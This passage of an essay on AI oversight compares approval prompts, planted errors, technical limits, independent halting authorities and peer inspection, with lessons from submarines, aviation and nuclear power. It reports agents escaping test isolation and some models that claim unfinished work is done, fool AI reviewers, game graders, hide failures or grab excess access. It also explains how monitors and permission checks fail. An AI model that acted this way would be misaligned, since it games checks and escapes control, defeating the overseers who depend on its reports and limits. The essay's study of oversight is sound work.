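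On Barkett and colleagues' test, this is much better evidence of learning than Anthropic's revision. OpenAI acted after the attack and after early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and the changes made its rules stricter at considerable cost. (It had changed its practices, but only promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy.)

However, the attack also changed OpenAI's incentives by embarrassing the company publicly and leading state officials to start asking questions. Learning and fear of further penalties would both make a company more careful after such a disaster, so the revision fits the incentive view too. But as with Cruise and Uber, the penalty came after the carelessness.

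OpenAI's next decision is harder to explain by convenience. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which required stronger safeguards under the company's own framework. A company that cared only about speed would have looked for a way to avoid that conclusion.

OpenAI had read its framework less strictly earlier in the year. In February, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. The agents in the July attack reportedly worked independently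 for days. Whoever was right, OpenAI was deciding whether its own rule applied to it, like the New York employers with their hiring software. Decoupling describes this kind of gap, but incentives could also explain it, since not applying the safeguards brought a saving.

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the report is right, then just after the attack the company was reorganising its safety work to prepare for a stock market listing, which would look like production pressure. OpenAI's denial makes the report unsafe to rely on.

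In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed isolation and monitoring among the company's main safeguards. Four months is too short to test for drift, which would be more likely after a long period without trouble.

### Handing the checking to AI

Both companies are also giving AI more of their own work, including checking other AI. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, "including defending against other models". Its monitoring is automatic until an alert reaches staff, and it eventually wants a system that can shut down dangerous work by itself. Anthropic's February plans include keeping records of all its critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. It also wants to automate much of the work of attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses.

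Anthropic wrote in its policy that opportunities for AI to commit serious sabotage would probably arise first inside the big AI companies. A model that a company relies on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe.

These are formal handovers, and the companies have announced many of them in advance. The volume of material to check is also a good reason for them. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the unauthorised board. Someone reading one message a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them all. Whether the handover is premature depends on how well AI does the checking.

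Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that AI work on hard-to-check tasks often looks better than it is. On large projects, the models he used skipped difficult parts and claimed to have finished. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Having a second AI review the work helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, and it was much more likely to miss cheating when no one had told it what kind to look for. Some projects that involved cheating accomplished less but got better reviews.

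OpenAI found something similar in its own training. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead, and it received a high reward because an automatic grader accepted the copy.

Greenblatt drew mainly on two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and gave them unusually long and difficult tasks. He estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that even human experts find hard to judge, including some safety research.

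He also found the models less trustworthy than he had expected from Anthropic's published descriptions. He thought this was partly because his own tasks were unusual and partly because Anthropic relied on its own measurements and its experience of using the models. He suspected that a commercial incentive to understate problems might explain some of the remaining difference. Better incentives could correct deliberate understatement, but they would help less if a company sincerely trusted the wrong measurements.

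Commercial pressure could make this kind of mistake worse, because customers complain about the faults they can see. Suppose an AI system makes serious errors in 10 of every 100 safety analyses, and reviewers can detect eight of them. The developers then eliminate seven of those eight and neither of the other two. The error rate reviewers see falls from 8% to 1%, while the true rate falls from 10% to 3%. The company would think the system made an eighth as many errors as before, when it still made almost a third as many.

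## Which oversight arrangements hold up as trust grows

A company that believes its AI system now makes an eighth as many errors as before will be tempted to check less, and some kinds of checking will weaken sooner than others. A check that depends on a person expecting to find something wrong weakens with every month in which nothing goes wrong. A hard limit in the software, or an inspector with no deadline, may last longer, though somebody can loosen the limit and the inspector can get used to what she sees.

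### Approving every action

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that approving an AI agent's actions one by one makes people worse at overseeing it. People who face a stream of requests stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at telling when the AI has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because it leaves operators unprepared to step in when they are most needed.

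Anthropic measured approval fatigue before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew the company was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

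The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did as well late in a session as early. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have let through, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to remove the requests. The testers were also working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, so a defender of the incentive view would expect them to be careless. Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed more than four in five dangerous commands at the start.

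Claude Code's ordinary users had more at stake, and many of them were dismantling the safeguard. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. This is one of the few cases in which anyone has measured how fast a safeguard erodes. (Turning off a request is more deliberate than forgetting a radio call, so it isn't a pure case of practical drift.)

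Anthropic judged the new arrangement by whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through the requests. That comparison is sensible for someone choosing between the two, but it sets a low standard for replacing human checks with an AI system, and the standard drops further when people check less carefully.

The evidence on loss of skill is more divided. Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can highlight possible growths during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study covered only colonoscopies done without it. In these, 19 experienced doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of patients in the three months after.

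In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

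Neither study assigned doctors at random, and the Norwegian figures are consistent with a modest loss of skill. The doctors in both countries kept performing colonoscopies throughout. A pharmacist who used to write orders and now only approves them loses much more practice, so the Norwegian result is only weak evidence that she would keep her skills.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. Working without AI takes time. If writing an order from scratch takes ten minutes, a hospital whose pharmacists wrote 20 of the day's 400 orders themselves would spend more than three hours a day on it. The paper also suggests requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's, but this did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Its argument relies on other people's research, and nobody has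 tested all these measures together.

They also raise a worry specific to AI. Developers often train their systems on signs of users' approval. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose plans are easy to skim, and people would then scrutinize those plans even less. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, poor human review would make the AI systems themselves worse.

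### Planted errors and random audits

Airport screeners have the pharmacists' problem in an extreme form, because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many countries require airports to plant fake threats. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does this at US checkpoints. Software adds the image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Managers review each screener's results every month, and anyone who spots too few fakes has to retrain.

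Planting errors keeps the error rate a checker sees from falling to zero, which makes Yin and colleagues' bonus scheme affordable. It would also show the hospital how well its pharmacists were checking. If the hospital planted errors in 2% of its 400 daily orders, it would have about 240 a month, enough to measure the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points. The hospital can't calculate that rate from real errors, because it doesn't know how many the team missed.

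Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting targets improves people's searching as well as measuring it. Students looked for a T among a dozen L-like shapes, and only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra screens with a T among 250 ordinary ones, the share with a T rose to 25%. The students then missed fewer Ts on the ordinary screens and raised hardly any more false alarms.

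Most alternatives have a worse record. Becker and colleagues list earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Making people wait before answering did not solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at.

But the benefit was narrow. When students had to find either a T or an O, planting mostly one letter helped them mainly with that letter. Eye tracking showed that planting drew their eyes towards shapes like the planted one but did not make them look at more of the screen. A pharmacist who keeps finding planted tenfold overdoses would presumably get better at finding those, but not at finding a weight in the wrong unit.

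Realistic fake threat images are also hard to make. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample of planted images. About a third looked artificial or showed an implausible situation, rising to 65% for loose items in trays. A screener's good score may therefore reflect only skill at spotting fakes.

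The wider record of American airports is poor. In 2015 undercover inspectors got weapons or explosive materials past TSA 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress that the results were consistent across every airport and that his team had found "layers of security simply missing". The failures involved technology and procedures as well as screeners' mistakes. A planted X-ray image tests whether a screener is looking at the screen, so it could not have exposed most of the problems with technology and procedures. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again found weaknesses in all three areas, although Good Morning America's source described an improvement.

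Testing can also become a formality. HSToday reports that airports' records of planted-image results were incomplete in every year GAO examined from 2009 to 2014, partly because the machines could not upload them automatically. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that TSA could not vouch for the quality of undercover tests run by airports' own staff. A separate team at headquarters ran better tests and referred nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but nobody had to act on the findings. By September 2018, three years after TSA created the process, it had formally resolved none of the nine. In some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start.

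Random audits, in which a second person fully checks a sample of the work, avoid the problem of fakes because every error is real, but they are weak against rare errors. If the hospital audited 5% of its orders, or 600 a month, it would come across an error that occurs once in 100 orders about six times a month, but one that occurs once in 10,000 orders only about every 17 months.

Planting problems for checkers to find should transfer to AI fairly well, because digital records are easy to alter and the method works on automated checkers too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into real records of Claude's coding work to test whether Anthropic's automated check would notice them. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the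 attacks to find weaknesses, so the check should miss fewer in ordinary use. With human checkers, the main drawback may be resentment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores.

### Limits that need no one's attention

An AI system can't use access it doesn't have, even if nobody is watching it. Engineers call the practice of giving software only the access its task requires *least privilege*. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full control of the whole account, which an automated check detected. If Claude had been unable to grant that role, preventing the mistake would not have depended on detecting it.

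Fatigue doesn't weaken a limit like this, but people can remove it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls running the assistant in an isolated environment "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Users who find the configuring tedious can instead turn off permission requests altogether. A long record without incidents makes it easier to argue for an exception, as the Black Hawks' frequent trips to Zakhu did.

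Designers can at least make it harder to loosen a limit by accident. Claude Code's new default mode ignores users' rules that are broad enough to let any command through. Its automated check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the mode or run the command herself.

Technical limits can fail as AI becomes more capable, even when nobody loosens them. OpenAI relied on isolation during its July tests, and its agents got around it. Isolation that held against last year's model may not hold against the next one, so companies have to try to break their own limits again with every new model.

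A limit also blocks only what its designer thought of. A maximum dose of 200 mg would not have stopped the 154 mg overdose that the hospital's system ordered after misreading the patient's weight. A rule requiring the weight to come from the hospital's own scales would have stopped it, but someone would have had to foresee the mistake.

Making actions reversible helps with mistakes nobody foresaw. If a company can restore deleted files for 30 days, its staff have a month to notice that an agent deleted the wrong ones. But this protection covers only some critical tasks. A hospital, for example, can withdraw a medication order only until the nurse gives the drug.

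A strict limit can also prevent a system from doing its job. In Hawley's view, the Air Force took Patriot out of the fight by banning it from firing without Air Force permission.

### An authority that can stop the work

The American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy believes at least one brazed pipe joint burst and flooded the engine room, according to Sullivan's testimony to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints that had to withstand sea pressure. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in all.

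Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow aim of keeping water out of submarines and getting them back to the surface if any gets in. As Sullivan describes it, three offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. One manages the project, including its cost and schedule, another sets the technical standards, and a third audits the work. Any of them can stop the process until the others have dealt with its objection.

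SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. Every weld and test within its scope must have a signed record, and the Navy does not certify work that lacks one, however good the work is. NASA's managers did the reverse the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when they expected Thiokol's engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan spoke. It lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines changed a great deal over those decades, so SUBSAFE can't account for all of the improvement, and Sullivan was not a neutral source because he was in charge of the programme's technical requirements. SUBSAFE still has the best safety record of any arrangement considered here.

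SUBSAFE did drift, however. In the mid-1980s, after audits had found discrepancies and several components had failed, a group of senior engineers reviewed the programme and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The crews' lives depended on those standards as much as before, so high stakes did not prevent the complacency. But the Navy found the drift before it lost a certified submarine. It had ordered an evaluation in 1984 and made the audit office independent in 1985, so the structure that Sullivan praised was partly a fix for the drift.

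A defender of the incentive view can reasonably credit incentives with some of the success, because many of the designers and senior managers go along on each submarine's sea trials. But staff also listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing in their annual training. The recording makes the danger vivid to people who have never seen an accident, which larger fines would not do.

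A signed record is only as reliable as the person who signs it. A metallurgist at Bradken, a foundry that supplied steel castings for Navy submarines, falsified strength test results for 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The steel was for parts of 30 submarines. HeraldNet reports that she invented results for 240 batches, nearly half of the high-strength steel the foundry made for submarines. She told investigators she may have done it because she thought testing at −100°F was "a stupid requirement", and decades without a disaster would have done nothing to change her mind. A colleague who was training to replace her exposed the fraud.

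Such an authority also needs enough expert staff to argue with the people building the submarine. Sullivan said compulsory staff cuts made him worry whether the Navy could keep providing them.

AI companies could copy the structure of the Navy's oversight. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that can halt a release without being overruled by managers who want to ship, and that also report their findings outside the company. The Navy's standards are much harder to copy. The Navy knows what a sound weld looks like and designs a new class of submarine only every decade or so, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave well in a new situation.

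Before it understood why *Thresher* had sunk, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive. An AI company could likewise restrict what its agents may do as soon as something unexplained happens, and ease the restriction once it has an explanation.

### Fresh evidence at every stage

Many companies release AI systems in stages, but the effect depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Barkett and colleagues point out that staging repeats NASA's mistake if the next stage goes ahead unless someone proves there is a problem. They would require positive evidence of safety at each stage and treat earlier successes as "precedent rather than proof".

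Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first preview of Claude Code's automated check to 24 March and its release to everyone to 10 July. Before making it the default in August, Anthropic ran its study with paid testers, had outsiders attack the system and fixed some of the weaknesses they found. Anthropic made a real effort to gather new evidence, but it decided for itself when that evidence was good enough, and its announcement does not name a result that would have stopped the rollout. Utah's agreement with Legion does better on this point, because it states in advance how often doctors must agree with the system.

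Rapid change is the main obstacle, as it was for the oil company's restarts. To show that its AI system makes a dangerous error in fewer than one order in 10,000, the hospital would need to carefully check about 30,000 orders in a row without finding such an error. That would take 75 days and 1,000 hours of pharmacists' time, which a hospital could manage. But if the vendor replaces the model every two months, the hospital would have to start over each time before it finished.

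The hospital could refuse updates, but then it would keep the old model's known faults. Or it could restart the count only after major changes, but then somebody would have to decide which changes are major, and the vendor would have good reason to describe each one as minor. Boeing, for example, got the 737 MAX approved as the twelfth variation on a 1960s aircraft rather than as a new design.

A long run of success makes it more tempting to skip each gate in a staged arrangement, because stopping looks more and more like a formality. The launch constraint that Mulloy kept waiving before *Challenger* was such a gate. Staging probably works best when the person who can grant a waiver gains nothing from going ahead.

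### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

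The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. NASA runs it because the agency has no power to punish pilots, and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the FAA. This incentive rewards people for information instead of penalizing them for harm. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Barkett and colleagues recommend the board as a model for AI because it is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

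Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the added safety came from reporting. The number of reports doesn't measure danger, since people choose what to report.

Voluntary reporting depends on people noticing that something is odd, which they are less likely to do as it becomes familiar. NASA's engineers filed fewer anomaly reports before each of the two shuttle disasters, and the *Gettysburg*'s sailors had got used to faulty equipment. Immunity from punishment doesn't help people notice. Independent investigation is less vulnerable to growing trust, because a crash triggers it however much people trusted the system. But it starts only after the harm, and the second 737 MAX crash happened before investigators had finished with the first.

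OpenAI might have benefited from both. With a central place for reports, it could have connected the warning signs that its teams saw before the July attack. OpenAI chose which week its outside investigators would examine, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself how far back to look.

A pilot who has nearly hit a mountain usually knows it and can report it, but the user of an AI agent may never find out that something went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by inventing files they could not find. However, AI companies can make reporting easier by keeping a complete record of what their agents did, as flight recorders do for aircraft.

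Reporting also conflicts with Weil's proposal to penalize near misses, because penalties would encourage companies to hide them. Aviation partly addresses this problem by reducing the interference between investigations and lawsuits. Victims' families can sue an airline, but they can't use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence.

### Inspection by rivals, with a price attached

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies realised that one careless operator could get everybody's reactors closed, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to grade each plant. The chief executives hear the grades in front of one another, and the industry's own insurer considers them when setting premiums.

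This arrangement ties incentives to structure more closely than any other considered here. Peer inspectors can correct overconfident managers, and the insurance premium gives those managers a reason to listen. Cyber insurers, by contrast, mostly had only questionnaires to assess their clients.

No American reactor has melted down since, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. The government tightened its own regulation over the same period, so it is hard to know how much the institute contributed. The institute's inspections did not always work. Its inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping in the control room. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither government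 nor industry inspectors had caught the damage.

Peach Bottom suggests that criticism from peers can be easy to ignore until a regulator acts. Davis-Besse suggests that inspectors can miss slow damage at a plant that seems to run well, so a long run without failures would weaken peer inspection. Inspectors from the same industry are also likely to share its habits. OpenAI and Anthropic both trusted that their tests were isolated, so an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI in June might not have objected to that assumption.

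AI companies would be less willing than nuclear companies to let rivals inspect them. Most American nuclear companies in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An inspection every two years would also miss several generations of models.

### The arrangements compared

No AI company has run no-fault reporting, an independent authority to halt work, or peer inspection for long enough to have a record, so the case for them in AI rests on analogy alone. Approval, planted errors, technical limits and staged release all have at least some evidence from AI itself.

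| Arrangement | What it depends on | Effect of a long run without failures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A person reading each request | Weakens it quickly | Fairly strong evidence that it fails, though much of it comes from one company's own study |
| Planted errors | Realistic fakes, and managers who act on the results | Little effect on the checker, but managers may stop following up | Good in the laboratory, uncertain in airports, early for AI |
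| Random audits | A second person doing the full check | Can weaken the second check too | Simple arithmetic favours them for common errors only |
| Technical limits and reversible actions | Sound engineering, and nobody loosening the limits | No direct effect, but exceptions become easier to justify | Direct but mixed, since OpenAI's isolation failed |
| Independent authority to halt work | Honest records, expert staff and separate auditors | Weakens it slowly, and audits can detect this | Strong record in one Navy programme, analogy for AI |
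| Staged deployment | New evidence for each version, and someone willing to stop | Makes waivers look reasonable | A few AI cases, all recent |
| No-fault reporting and independent investigation | People noticing what is odd, and investigators who set their own scope | Reduces reports of familiar faults, but barely affects investigation | Long record in aviation with many other causes, analogy for AI |
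| Peer inspection tied to insurance | Inspectors who can recognise danger, and companies willing to let them in | Can make inspectors less suspicious | Good but imperfect record in nuclear power, analogy for AI |
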